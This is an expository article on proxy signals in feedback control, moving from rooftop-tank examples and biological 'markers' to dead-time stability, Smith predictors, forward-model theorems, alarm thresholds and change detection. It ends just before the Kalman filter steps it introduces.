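# Proxy signals in feedback control when the intended outcome is too slow to sense

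## Acting on a signal that stands for the result

In feedback control, a proxy signal is a measurable quantity that a controller acts on instead of the result that matters. Controllers need proxy signals when the result arrives too late to guide the action, or when no sensor can detect it. A thirsty person stops drinking well before the water has reached the blood. Blood starts to clot at a cut, although platelets (the cell fragments that begin a clot) cannot sense the cut itself. Operators in a chemical plant hold a temperature steady because a purity reading would come too late. In each case the controller gains time but loses some accuracy. Engineers call this practice inferential control, and some philosophers of biology write about "markers".

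A rooftop water tank illustrates the parts of a feedback system. A pump in the basement fills the tank through a long pipe, and a gauge in the tank sends down a reading every few minutes. The controller is whatever turns a signal into action. Here it is the switch that runs the pump; in other systems it may be a nerve circuit, a cell, an institution or a learned program. Pumping is the action, and a full tank is the intended outcome, the result the action is for. The dead time is the interval between switching on the pump and the first change in the gauge reading. If the switch stops the pump only when the gauge reads "full", the level overshoots its target because the reading is already some minutes old.

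A flow meter on the pump avoids the delay. It counts litres as they leave the basement, and the switch can stop the pump once enough have passed. The count is a proxy signal for how full the tank is. It is fast but can be wrong. If a pipe joint leaks, or someone upstairs is running a bath, the count will reach its target while the tank is still half empty.

### Slow outcomes and hidden ones

The gauge in this example works, but its reading comes late. Other outcomes offer no usable reading at all, and engineers tend to treat the two problems together. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Single Variable Inferential Control (IC)* groups variables that nobody measures directly with those whose measurements lag too far behind. Joseph (1999) gives examples of both in *A Tutorial on Inferential Control and its Applications*. In distillation columns, the instrument that measures product purity needs time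 to purge its sample line and heat the sample, so plants often control the temperature partway up the column instead. In polymer reactors, the viscosity reading comes late, while the torque on a motor gives an immediate indication. Industrial dryers are closer to the unmeasured case, since plants usually can't measure the moisture inside the solids.

A slow outcome eventually becomes measurable, so a controller can use it to correct the proxy. A process engineer answering a reader's question on ISA Interchange, an automation blog, recommends controlling an early intermediate variable and using the delayed analysis to raise or lower that variable's target. If the outcome stays hidden, the controller can't make this correction, and the proxy is only as good as whatever established it, whether an engineer's model or natural selection.

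Joseph's equations also show how a controller can hold a proxy perfectly steady and still miss the outcome. Let *u* be the action and *d* a disturbance, and measure the outcome *y* and the proxy *s* as departures from their targets. In the simplest linear case (Joseph's coefficients also carry the timing, which plain numbers leave out):

*y* = *au* + *bd*

*s* = *cu* + *ed*

A controller that keeps *s* at zero must set *u* = −(*e*/*c*)*d*. Putting that into the first line leaves an error in the outcome of

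*y* = (*b* − *ae*/*c*)*d*

which vanishes only when *b*/*a* = *e*/*c*. In words, the disturbance and the action must move the proxy in the same proportion as they move the outcome. A weak pump passes this test, because it lowers the litre count and the tank level together, and running the pump for longer repairs both. A leak fails it. The leak never touches the meter, so *e* is zero and the whole of the loss, *bd*, stays in the tank. Whether a signal is a good proxy therefore depends on which disturbances are likely to occur, as well as on how closely signal and outcome move together on an ordinary day.

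### Starting and stopping

Proxy signals start and stop actions. A start signal stands for a condition that already exists and calls for action, such as a wound. A stop signal usually stands for an effect that the action has set in motion but that has not yet occurred, so it is closer to a forecast.

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of a start signal and one of a stop signal. The start signal is a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a vessel-wall protein that platelets meet when the vessel is injured. The stop signal is the stretching of the stomach during a meal. Food must be digested, cross the gut wall and travel through the bloodstream before it feeds any tissue. This commonly takes several hours, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. The outcome is also partly hidden, since "adequate nutrition" covers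 many nutrients in many organs and no single reading would capture it.

An action need not have a stop signal of this kind. Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that clotting ends because of feedback on whether the clot has worked, though they leave the possibility open. Other philosophers set stricter conditions for goal-directedness. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama hold that behaviour is truly goal-directed only if the system starts it in relation to a goal, adjusts it along the way, and ends it depending on whether the goal has been reached or is worth giving up. They are writing about behaviour that involves nerves and muscles, and a platelet would probably not meet these conditions.

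### Feedback or feedforward

Feedback responds to a result, while feedforward acts on a predicted effect before it is measured. Control Global's *Using Feedforward Control To Deal With Disturbances* illustrates feedback with a man who puts on a jacket on a chilly morning and takes it off once he starts to sweat. Leaving the jacket at home because sun was forecast would have been feedforward. A chemical engineering chapter from UC Santa Barbara says feedback struggles when delays are long or when variables can't be measured while the plant is running. But IEEE's *Feedforward systems* notes that feedforward's performance depends entirely on the quality of the model or of the disturbance measurement, because no error signal comes back to correct it.

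A signal from the mouth can be described as either feedback or feedforward, which can make the literature confusing. Suppose that sensors in the throat respond to each swallow, and that their activity slows drinking. This is feedback with respect to the behaviour, since drinking produces a signal that acts back on drinking. But the drinker stops when the blood has hardly changed, in anticipation of a later change, so the same signal is feedforward with respect to the body's internal state. A writer who uses either label needs to say which variable it refers to.

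Joseph's controller can likewise be seen as either feedback or feedforward. It reads a secondary measurement inside the running process, which looks like ordinary feedback. It then subtracts the part of that reading that its own recent action explains, and treats the remainder as evidence of a disturbance that has yet to reach the outcome. Joseph describes the equation for how well it rejects disturbances as "very similar to a feedforward controller". Seeing it as feedforward makes it easier to see what can go wrong. A drinker whose throat signal overestimates the water in each swallow will stop too early, and the error will be detectable only later, in the blood.

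### What makes something a marker

Hill and colleagues give the fullest philosophical account of such signals. Their "marker" is a physical entity that indicates an object or event that requires, or may require, action. Their formal definition has four clauses, which specify when some *x* is a marker for some *y*, given an organism, a goal and an environment.

1. The organism's behaviour, in pursuit of the goal, is directed towards *y*. For a foraging animal *y* is food.
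2. *x* and *y* are different things. The smell of a fruit is one thing and the fruit another.
3. Either *x* is a feature of *y*, or *x* is wholly distinct from *y* but systematically associated with it. The colour of a fruit is a feature of the fruit. A laboratory light that regularly comes on before a monkey gets juice is wholly distinct from the juice.
4. The organism could use *x* to achieve the goal.

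"Organism" is shorthand here for anything from a colony to a single platelet or antibody. The word "could" in the fourth clause allows a smell to be a marker for food before any animal has come to rely on it, which leaves room for learning. The first clause fits start signals better than stop signals, because behaviour can plainly be directed towards a wound or a fruit, whereas well-fed tissue is more naturally the goal itself. Hill and colleagues nonetheless count the stretched stomach as a marker for progress towards adequate nutrition. Their informal description covers this case, but their formal one must be read loosely to include it.

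The paper derives its standards for markers from standards for action. An action is *reliable* if the system performs it repeatedly over time, *accurate* if it is the right action in the right circumstances, and *timely* if it comes neither too early nor too late. It is *effective* if it achieves what the opportunity or danger called for, such as getting the food or escaping the predator. A good marker secures action that meets these standards. The size of the response also matters, since a clot can be too small to stop the bleeding or large enough to block the vessel.

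The first three concern the match between the signal, the action and the moment, but effectiveness also depends on what happens afterwards. An animal may approach the right food at the right time and lose it to a faster rival, even though the marker was accurate. So a single result is weak evidence for or against a proxy signal.

Hill and colleagues claim that a marker's physical form is arbitrary. They call the collagen sequence M1 and imagine three variants. M2 differs from it, perhaps a good deal, but starts clotting just as well. M3 may differ only slightly, yet platelets respond to it unreliably or late, and the patient may bleed to death. M4 triggers clotting faster than M1 and protects better. A purely physical description of the four molecules would not be enough to sort them into these groups, because the sorting depends on what happens when a platelet in a real vessel touches each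 one. The sorting would also change if clots became the greater danger, since the sluggish response to M3 would then be an advantage.

"Arbitrary" may be a stronger word than the argument needs. The organism's receptors must be able to detect a marker, and the marker must accompany the right event. These requirements rule out nearly everything. The remaining claim is that any signal that works equally well can be substituted for the marker. Engineers assume this when they swap a viscosity reading for motor torque. Substitution also lets animals acquire new markers, because a light, a touch or a sound can each come to stand for the same food.

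### Two kinds of mistake

On this account, a response can go wrong in two ways. First, a normally reliable marker can appear where no response is needed. The collagen sequence normally goes with injury, but it can also be exposed on a diseased patch of artery wall where there is no injury to seal. Platelets respond as they would at a wound, and the clot may block the artery. Second, a response may be needed but the marker is a poor one. When the signal at a wound is M3, the clot forms late or not at all.

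The two kinds of mistake can look alike from the outside, but they need different repairs. A controller that makes the first kind needs more information about its situation, perhaps from a second signal that is present in one circumstance and absent in the other. A sharper version of the same signal would not help, since the platelet already detects the sequence correctly. For the second kind, a better signal is enough. The first kind is also the one that others can exploit, as in mimicry, and it is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people steer by it.

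Neither kind requires anything to be broken. In *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) distinguish mistakes from malfunctions, such as disease or damage, and from mere failures, which happen to an organism, as when an avalanche crushes it. Their standard example of a mistake is a broody hen sitting on a golf ball. The hen is healthy and her senses work normally, but she cannot tell a golf ball from an egg. Whether an act counts as a mistake also depends on the environment it is judged against. In *Getting it wrong*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2025) describe a wolf that slips into a ravine and lands beside some prey, which makes the slip a mistake in walking but not in hunting.

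The scheme applies to machines only indirectly. According to *Biological mistakes* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2026), software, hardware and tools can make mistakes only in relation to the living thing that built or uses them. On that view, when the tank leaks, the pump switch falls short of a standard that belongs to the people who want water.

### What fixes the goal

Calling a behaviour a mistake assumes that we can say what it was for, and philosophers dispute this even in simple cases. Hill and colleagues build on Ernest Nagel, who held in 1979 that saying a part has a function presupposes that it contributes to a goal of a goal-directed system. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a difficulty for Nagel in *Teleology, Error, and the Human Immune System* (1984). In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells with the same goal-directed machinery it uses against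 an infection. If we infer the goal from that machinery, Nagel seems forced to say that the goal of the attack is to destroy the body.

Hill and colleagues reply that the objection confuses the marker with what it marks. Foreign molecules are markers for infectious agents. When a molecule on a body cell is indistinguishable from one of them, the immune system responds to the marker and attacks that cell by mistake, though the goal is still to destroy the infection.

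The reply shows how a misdirected attack is possible, but it needs a further premise to settle which target was the right one. In a patient whose immune system attacks the same tissue year after year, the molecule is systematically associated with body cells, so association alone cannot establish that it marks infection. The paper relies on its earlier premise that organisms have survival goals such as fighting infection. It does not argue for this premise, though most biologists would probably accept it. Matthen and Levy drew a bolder conclusion from their case, that explaining immune errors requires attributing intentional states, something like beliefs, to the immune system. *How Not to Explain the Errors of the Immune System* (2022) rejects that conclusion and argues that immunology neither uses nor needs such explanations.

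In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) defend the rival view that guidance always comes from a larger "field" surrounding the guided thing. On their theory, internal mechanisms make the response possible, but only the field directs it. A homing torpedo dragged off course by a current turns back towards its target because it is still inside the sound coming from the ship. Its electronics are necessary, but they contain no information about where the ship is. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) add the case of dung beetles that steer by the Milky Way. The beetles could no longer keep a straight course when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the night sky.

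Against this, Hill and colleagues cite the worm *C. elegans*, which finds the bacteria it eats by smell. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, so worms approach them and risk infection. After a bad experience, the worms learn to avoid that odour. Since the bacteria have not changed, the worms' response to the marker must have changed.

The disagreement is partly about words. Babcock and McShea count the chemical gradient around a food source as a field, so they could call the odour a field where the other account calls it a marker. They also allow fields inside the body, such as a hormone acting on a group of cells, which would let them describe a stop signal for eating. The more substantial disagreement is over error. If a decoy makes the same noise as the ship, field theory explains well why the torpedo turns towards it. But to say that the torpedo has gone to the wrong place, one also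 has to mention the ship, which is not in the sound field around the decoy. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of field theory, places the theory among the views that explain the ends of living things in nonnormative terms, and the decoy shows that such terms leave out error. A theory of proxy signals has to include both the signal and what it stands for, because failures occur when the two diverge.

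## What a delay does to feedback, and how prediction compensates

Suppose the pump in the tank example delivers 10 litres a minute, the gauge reading is always 3 minutes old, and the target is 100 litres. Starting from empty, the tank reaches 100 litres after 10 minutes, but at that moment the gauge shows 70. The gauge shows 100 three minutes later, when the tank already holds 130. The extra 30 litres went in while the reading was on its way, so

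overshoot = rate × dead time

In this formula, the overshoot does not depend on the target. A tank with a target of 1,000 litres would also end up 30 litres over, which hardly matters, but one with a target of 20 litres would end up with 50. Slowing the pump to 1 litre a minute cuts the overshoot to 3 litres, but filling the original tank then takes more than an hour and a half. Eating rate matters for the same reason, because a fast eater has more food in transit when a signal arrives.

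The switch can also keep the fast pump and stop it when the gauge reads 70. The tank then holds exactly 100 litres if the pump adds 10 litres a minute and the gauge is 3 minutes late, because the true level is 30 litres above the reading. If the pump adds 12 litres a minute instead, the tank holds 70 + 36 = 106 litres. If the rate is 10 but the gauge is 4 minutes late, it holds 110. Even a poor forecast still helps. At 12 litres a minute, waiting for a reading of 100 would have left 136 litres in the tank, so stopping at 70 removes 30 of the 36 litres of overshoot.

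### How fast a delayed correction can be

Filling a tank once is a simple case, because the pump only has to stop. Suppose instead that the household draws water steadily, and the controller runs the pump a little faster or slower than the draw to hold the level at its target. Let *x* be the departure from the target, *T* the dead time and *K* the gain, which is the size of the correction for each litre of error. The controller has only the old reading to work with, so

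d*x*/d*t* = −*K* *x*(*t* − *T*)

With a gain of 0.1 per minute, a reading 20 litres below the target makes the pump run 2 litres a minute above the draw. Without a delay, any gain would bring the level back to the target, and a higher gain would do so sooner, but with a delay, a high gain makes the level swing above and below the target.

The stability limit is the gain at which a swing neither grows nor dies away. Try *x* = sin *ωt*. The left side of the equation becomes *ω* cos *ωt* and the right side −*K* sin(*ωt* − *ωT*). The two sides match if the delay shifts the sine by a quarter of a cycle, so that *ωT* = π/2, and if *ω* = *K*. Together these give

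*KT* = π/2 ≈ 1.57

At this limit a full swing lasts four dead times, so the reading lags the level by a quarter of a cycle. When the level falls through its target, the reading still shows the earlier peak, and the controller makes its strongest downward correction when it should make none. If the lag were longer than a quarter of a cycle, the corrections would push the level away from its target for more of the time than they pushed it back, and the swings would grow.

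A similar trial gives the limit for an approach without oscillation. Let the error shrink smoothly, as *x* = e^(−*λt*). Substituting this and cancelling the common factor leaves

*KT* = *λT* e^(−*λT*)

The right side is largest when *λT* = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. If *KT* is any larger, no value of *λ* satisfies the equation, and the level has to cross its target before it can settle. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the full sequence of behaviours, in units of time that make the gain equal to 1. With a dead time of 3 minutes it becomes:

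| *KT* | Gain *K*, per minute | Behaviour of the level |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.37 | up to 0.12 | returns to the target without crossing it, if it was steady beforehand |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | 0.12 to 0.52 | crosses the target repeatedly, in shrinking swings |
| 1.57 | 0.52 | swings by a constant amount, 12 minutes per cycle |
| above 1.57 | above 0.52 | swings more and more widely |

At the highest gain that avoids overshoot, a tank that is 30 litres short is about 19 litres short after 3 minutes, 10 after 6 and 5 after 9. A higher gain corrects the shortfall faster but causes some overshoot, and at about four times the no-overshoot limit the loop becomes unstable. Doubling the dead time halves both of these gain limits.

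A worked example in the textbook *Control Theory Tutorial* plots the same kind of loop with a gain of 5 and delays of 0, 0.25 and 0.33. The products of gain and delay are 0, 1.25 and 1.65. Only the loop with the longest delay exceeds the stability limit, and it is unstable.

Engineers often express the limit as an angle. A loop's phase margin is the extra lag, measured as a fraction of a cycle, that it can tolerate before its corrections start to amplify its oscillations. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a delay reduces this margin by the crossover frequency times the delay. The crossover frequency is roughly the highest frequency at which the loop still responds strongly, so a given delay reduces the margin more in a fast loop than in a slow one. In the tank, the crossover frequency is *K* and the margin without delay is π/2, which gives the same limit as before.

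Plant roots may show what happens beyond the limit. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto, 2026) models the roots of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed, which grow in waves on flat agar. The root tip senses gravity within about a minute, but the hormone auxin takes roughly 2 hours to become unevenly spread between the upper and lower sides, which bends the root. The model uses the tank's equation with the sine of the angle in place of the angle, which keeps the swings from growing indefinitely. The period is again about four delays, or 8 hours, and it was about the same with three other response curves.

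The images were single snapshots of the roots, so the team measured the length of root in each wave and found that it matched the growth expected in four delays. This is moderate support, because the growth speed and the delay were both estimates, and a rival model attributes much of the waving to twisting. Dead time can also arise outside the sensor. Nearly all of the root's delay comes after sensing, so a faster gravity sensor would hardly help it.

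### The Smith predictor

Stopping at 70 works for a pump that has one speed and fills the tank from empty. A controller that keeps changing the flow has to keep updating the same forecast. The engineer O. J. M. Smith published a way to do this in 1957, now called the Smith predictor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) gives its equations.

1. Every command to the pump also goes to an internal model of the pump and tank.
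2. The model computes the level now, *y*₀, without any delay. It also computes the level 3 minutes ago, *y*ₙ, which is what the gauge ought to show at this moment.
3. The controller subtracts *y*ₙ from the actual reading, *y*. The difference is whatever the model has failed to explain, such as a leak or a pump that is stronger than expected.
4. It adds this difference to the undelayed prediction and acts on the result, *y* − *y*ₙ + *y*₀.

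If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the tank, the difference in step 3 is zero and the controller acts on the true present level. Wafi's algebra shows that the delay then drops out of the part of the equations that determines stability, so the designer can choose a gain as if there were no delay. However, if the delay lies between the command and its effect, the process still follows a new target one dead time late. The controller also cannot detect a disturbance until it appears in the measurement, because the model receives only the controller's own commands.

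Suppose the true rate is 12 litres a minute but the model uses 10. After 8 minutes and 50 seconds, the gauge reads 70, while the model predicts a present level of 88.3 and a gauge reading of 58.3. Adding the difference of 11.7 to 88.3 gives a corrected signal of 100, so the pump stops with 106 litres in the tank, just as it would under the rule of stopping at 70. The delayed reading corrects the model's error up to 3 minutes ago, and the extra 6 litres are its error over the last 3 minutes. Three minutes later, the gauge reading and the corrected signal are both 106, and a controller that could drain the tank would start draining it.

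A steady leak causes a permanent error. Suppose the tank loses 2 litres a minute that the model doesn't include, and the controller holds its corrected signal at exactly 100 litres. The pump must add an extra 2 litres a minute to keep the level constant, so the model always calculates that the tank has gained 6 litres over the past 3 minutes, although the real level hasn't moved. The controller adds those 6 litres to the reading, and the tank stays at 94 litres. In *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, Grimholt and Skogestad excluded processes that accumulate their input, as a tank does, because the original design does not work for them. Later modifications fix this problem.

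Wafi shows that, for processes that settle by themselves, an error in the model's gain or delay re-enters the loop as leftover feedback, and gives sufficient conditions for that feedback to be harmless. If only the gain is wrong, the condition does not depend on the length of the delay. A 20 per cent error is then safe if the loop, designed as if there were no delay, amplifies changes in the target less than fivefold at every frequency. If only the delay is wrong, the permitted error shrinks as the designer makes the loop faster, because a timing error that barely affects slow changes can reverse the sign of a fast oscillation.

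A predictor can make the loop unstable when the real delay is shorter than the model's, as well as when it is longer. Grimholt and Skogestad tuned a predictor tightly for a process with a delay of 1 and then varied the real delay. The loop was stable around 1, but unstable when the delay was between 0.34 and 0.55, between 1.48 and 1.85, or at least 2.38. An ordinary PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, becomes unstable only when the delay is longer than expected.

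They also compared the controllers' performance at the same standard of robustness, using a PI controller (a PID controller without the rate-of-change term) as the baseline. For a process that consists only of delay, the Smith predictor cut the error by 11 per cent. Where the delay was as long as the process's own response time, the predictor cut the error by 23 per cent and PID cut it by 27. Where the response time was twenty times the delay, the predictor was 8 per cent worse than the baseline and PID was 35 per cent better. They recommend tuning a simpler controller well instead of using the Smith predictor. These results are strong evidence against that design but weaker evidence against prediction in general, because a controller that uses the error's rate of change already extrapolates a short way ahead.

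Wafi's simulations show that a predictor can still be useful when a controller has been trained without a delay. Wafi trained a neural network to control a process with no delay, then fixed the network's parameters and added delays. Alone, the network could handle delays of up to about 20 seconds in a process that takes some minutes to respond. With a Smith predictor attached, it followed its target about equally well at all the delays shown, even in an unstable version of the process, whose output runs away without control. Wafi does not treat these short runs as proof of stability, because an internal error can grow in an unstable process while the output still looks good.

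A predictor can also correct its model as each reading arrives. In *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*, Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022) analyse a controller that continuously estimates both the state of the process and the delayed signal still in transit, and corrects both estimates with each late measurement. They were interested in movement, where vision adds a delay of 110 to 160 milliseconds to the loop. Their design can control unstable processes that most Smith predictors cannot, and a modified version behaves much like a Smith predictor. The discussion of delayed results covers how an animal could learn such a model.

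### Must a controller contain a forward model?

Visual feedback for a primate's arm can take 200 to 300 milliseconds, while a fast arm movement lasts about 150. Many neuroscientists infer that the brain predicts the arm's position from the commands it has already sent. *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model* (Volkinshtein and Meir, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, moving well requires this kind of prediction.

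Their definition of a forward model is about information. A controller has one if its memory, together with the latest delayed observation, is enough to fix the exact present state of the process. In symbols, there is a function *F* such that

present state = *F*(memory, delayed observation)

The theorem has four main conditions, along with a technical one that rules out badly behaved control signals.

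- The process is deterministic, and the controller observes its complete state exactly, after a fixed delay.
- Every task is possible from every state, and no permitted action takes the process outside the set of states under study.
- New tasks can arrive at any time, and the controller performs every sequence of them correctly. "Correctly" may mean optimally, for example reaching each target in the shortest possible time.
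- For any two different states, at least one task calls for different opening actions.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the controller has no forward model. Then there must be two occasions on which its memory and its delayed observation are the same but the true present state differs. Suppose also that it receives the same new task on both occasions, and that the task requires a different first action from each state. The controller's memory and inputs are identical, so it takes the same first action both times, and that action must be wrong on at least one occasion. This contradicts the assumption that the controller always performs correctly.

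Their simplest example is a quantity that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which the controller must move to a target as fast as possible by pushing fully up or fully down. If the quantity might be at either of two positions, a target halfway between them requires an upward push from the lower one and a downward push from the upper one. The controller must tell the two positions apart to succeed, so it needs a forward model. But if the only targets ever set are −1 and 1, the controller can push down for the first and up for the second without knowing where the quantity is, so it needs neither a memory nor a model. The fourth condition excludes such cases, so the need for a model depends on the variety of tasks as well as on the delay.

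The same condition limits how the theorem applies to arm movements. For reaching movements that are as smooth as possible, Volkinshtein and Meir prove that a model is necessary when the time allowed can vary from task to task. When the time is fixed, infinitely many pairs of states share an opening action for every target, and the proof no longer works. A model might still be necessary in that case, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient and the paper does not show that they are the weakest possible.

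The theorem's larger omissions are noise and approximate success. If the process is partly random, a controller can't determine its exact state, however much it remembers. It can at most hold probabilities for the possible states. The theorem also doesn't cover controllers that perform well but not perfectly, such as the slow tank controller, which reacts only to the latest reading and remembers nothing. That controller still brings the level to its target, but not in the shortest time, so it isn't a counterexample.

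Later work on artificial agents has moved towards these cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model must become more accurate as the agent's performance improves. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to randomness and incomplete observation, and finds that randomised agents yield a poorer model. Both papers concern models of how the environment changes, whereas Volkinshtein and Meir's forward model recovers the present state from an old observation.

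"Contain" also has a weak meaning here, since the proof shows only that the function *F* exists, not that any part of the controller computes it. A record of recent commands would meet the definition, because anyone who knew how the process worked could start from the old observation and replay the commands up to the present. The theorem therefore gives neuroscientists a reason to expect the information somewhere in the brain, but not necessarily in a separate circuit that simulates the arm.

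### Being slow, predicting, or finding a faster signal

A controller with dead time can keep its gain low, predict the effect of what it has already done, or act on a signal that arrives sooner. Keeping the gain low is the simplest, and for a tank it only slows the correction, but it doesn't always work. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) considers a quantity that grows by itself at a rate *ρ*, multiplying by e, about 2.7, in a time 1/*ρ*. Plain proportional feedback needs a gain above *ρ* to stop the growth. Once the delay reaches 1/*ρ*, no gain works, because any gain high enough to stop the growth makes the quantity swing out of control. If the gauge reads 3 minutes late, such a controller could not contain anything that multiplies by 2.7 in 3 minutes or less. It would need to use prediction or an earlier signal.

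Running cockroaches detect a wall sooner by touch than by sight, because vision has a longer latency, and many species live in dim places. *Feedback Control as a Framework for Understanding Tradeoffs in Biology* (Cowan, Ankaralı and colleagues, 2014) describes how the insects run alongside a wall with an antenna bent against it, reportedly following up to 25 turns a second. Blinding them makes little difference. The simplest controller that reproduces their turns needs both the wall's distance and the speed at which it is approaching, so the cockroach combines a fast touch signal with a short extrapolation of the wall's distance.

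The flow meter on the basement pump gives a faster signal than the tank reading. Volkinshtein and Meir's theorem doesn't cover this case, because its controller observes the process only after the delay. If the pump runs at 12 litres a minute instead of 10, a controller that forecasts from the old rate ends up with 106 litres in the tank. A controller that uses the measured flow stops the pump at 100 litres, as long as nothing leaks. A fast signal may also be noisy, and the controller then has to weight it against the slower reading.

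## Choosing between fast rough signals and slow accurate ones

A controller that acts on a fast signal often acts without being sure. A rustle in the grass may be a lion or the wind, and an animal that waits to see which has given up most of its head start. Let *p* be the probability that action is needed, c(false) the cost of acting when it isn't, and c(missed) the extra cost of doing nothing when it is. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c(false), and holding back carries one of *p* × c(missed). Acting is the cheaper choice when

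*p* > c(false) / (c(false) + c(missed))

The probability threshold for responding is one half if a missed response and a false alarm do equal harm, and 1 per cent if a missed response does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as pain, vomiting and anxiety, are so often triggered when there is no threat. In Nesse's example, fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so an animal that hears a noise should flee whenever the chance that a lion made it exceeds 1 per cent. The formula above gives the same threshold, because failing to flee from a lion loses the animal 9,900 more calories than fleeing. The false alarm rate is 99 per cent only for noises exactly at the threshold, though Nesse gives that figure for all flights. If half the noises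 that make the animal flee have a 1 per cent chance of coming from a lion and the other half have a 50 per cent chance, about three flights in four are needless.

Earthquake warnings show how much the threshold matters. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) simulated an ideal warning system and 10 million Californian earthquakes. The system had the size and position of every earthquake immediately, but the shaking at any one site still varied around the forecast by about a factor of two. The table describes a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than a fifth of gravity, and whose damage costs 100 times as much as taking precautions. A few entries follow from the paper's cost formula.

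| Act when the chance of damage exceeds | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% |

Acting only when damage is more likely than not misses most of the damage, because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones and together cause most of the damaging shaking, even though each is unlikely to shake the site hard. For this user the rule puts the threshold lower still, at 1 per cent. A printer who pays $200 to stop the presses and $1,000 if they jam should stop them only when the chance of a jam reaches 20 per cent. Even perfect warnings would save only 80 per cent of the printer's losses, because each stop still costs $200.

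A better signal reduces the number of errors on either side of the threshold but doesn't change the threshold itself, which depends only on how bad each kind of error is.

### Gathering evidence over time

The rule above treats the choice as now or never, but many controllers can take another reading first. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, gives each reading a score. If *f*₁(*x*) is the probability of the reading *x* when action is needed and *f*₀(*x*) its probability when it is not, the score is

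log( *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*) )

which is positive when the reading favours action. The controller adds up the scores and decides as soon as the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. An upper limit of log 100, or about 4.6, keeps the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent at most. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount the proof by Wald and Wolfowitz in 1948 that, for independent readings, no test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average. This is true whether or not action is needed.

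Wald's test assumes that the answer stays the same throughout. A controller waiting for a start signal has a different problem, because conditions are normal at first and change at an unknown moment. If it simply kept a running total, a long quiet spell would push the total far below zero, and the evidence of a change would first have to make up that ground. E. S. Page's CUSUM procedure ("cumulative sum"), published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

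new total = max(0, old total + score)

One way to detect a change is to keep a running total across readings and raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a signal whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th reading, a change too small to see on a graph. With a limit of 2, the procedure took 60 readings to detect the change. A limit of 1 would have been quicker, but it would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112. An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares only the newest reading with a limit. It has the best chance of catching a change the moment it happens, but it is usually slower to detect small changes because it doesn't use the information in earlier readings.

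When false alarms are rare, the average delay of CUSUM is approximately

delay ≈ log(readings between false alarms) / information per reading

The information per reading is the average score after the change, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For a normally distributed signal, it is half the square of the shift, with the shift measured in standard deviations. Xie and colleagues report that no procedure can do better than this in the limit of rare false alarms. The result assumes that both probability distributions are known. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) replaces the exact score with an approximation, so it can only bound the extra delay.

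With this formula one can compare a poor signal that arrives at once with a good one that arrives late. Say the controller can tolerate one false alarm per 10,000 readings, and log 10,000 is 9.21. A proxy signal that carries 0.5 nats per reading, which corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation, detects the change in

9.21 / 0.5 ≈ 18 readings

An accurate signal carries 2 nats per reading, or a shift of two standard deviations, but has a dead time of 60 readings. It takes

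60 + 9.21 / 2 ≈ 65 readings

The proxy is much faster. Its delay would match the accurate signal's 64.6 readings only if its information fell to 9.21 / 64.6, or about 0.14 nats per reading, which is a fourteenth of what the accurate signal carries. Most of the accurate signal's delay is dead time, which extra accuracy does not shorten.

Which signal detects a change first also depends on the accurate signal's dead time. The accurate signal needs 4.6 readings and the 0.5-nat proxy needs 18.4, so the accurate signal is faster if its dead time is below about 14 readings. Stricter limits on false alarms also slightly favour the accurate signal. At one false alarm per million readings, the proxy needs at least 0.21 nats per reading to be as fast. These are estimates, since the formula leaves out smaller terms that matter when the delays are short.

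### Estimating a quantity that drifts

A controller often needs to know how much of something there is, as well as whether a change has occurred. Return to the rooftop tank, and let the household now draw water irregularly, so that the level wanders by about 2 litres in a minute. Its variance then grows by *q* = 4 square litres a minute. The gauge has a standard error of 1 litre, but its reading is 3 minutes old. As an estimate of the present level, the reading has an error variance of

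*s*² + *qT* = 1 + 4 × 3 = 13

where *s*² is the variance of the gauge's own error and *T* the dead time. That is a standard error of 3.6 litres, nearly all of it due to age. A pressure sensor at the foot of the pipe gives a current reading, but the pump shakes it, and its standard error is 3 litres. It is three times as noisy as the gauge and still the better guide to the level now.

The controller can also combine the two signals. If their errors are independent, the most precise weighted average weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance. Here the pressure sensor gets 59 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.3 litres.

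A Kalman filter applies the same weighting continuously, so that earlier readings count as well. In this simple case it repeats three steps.

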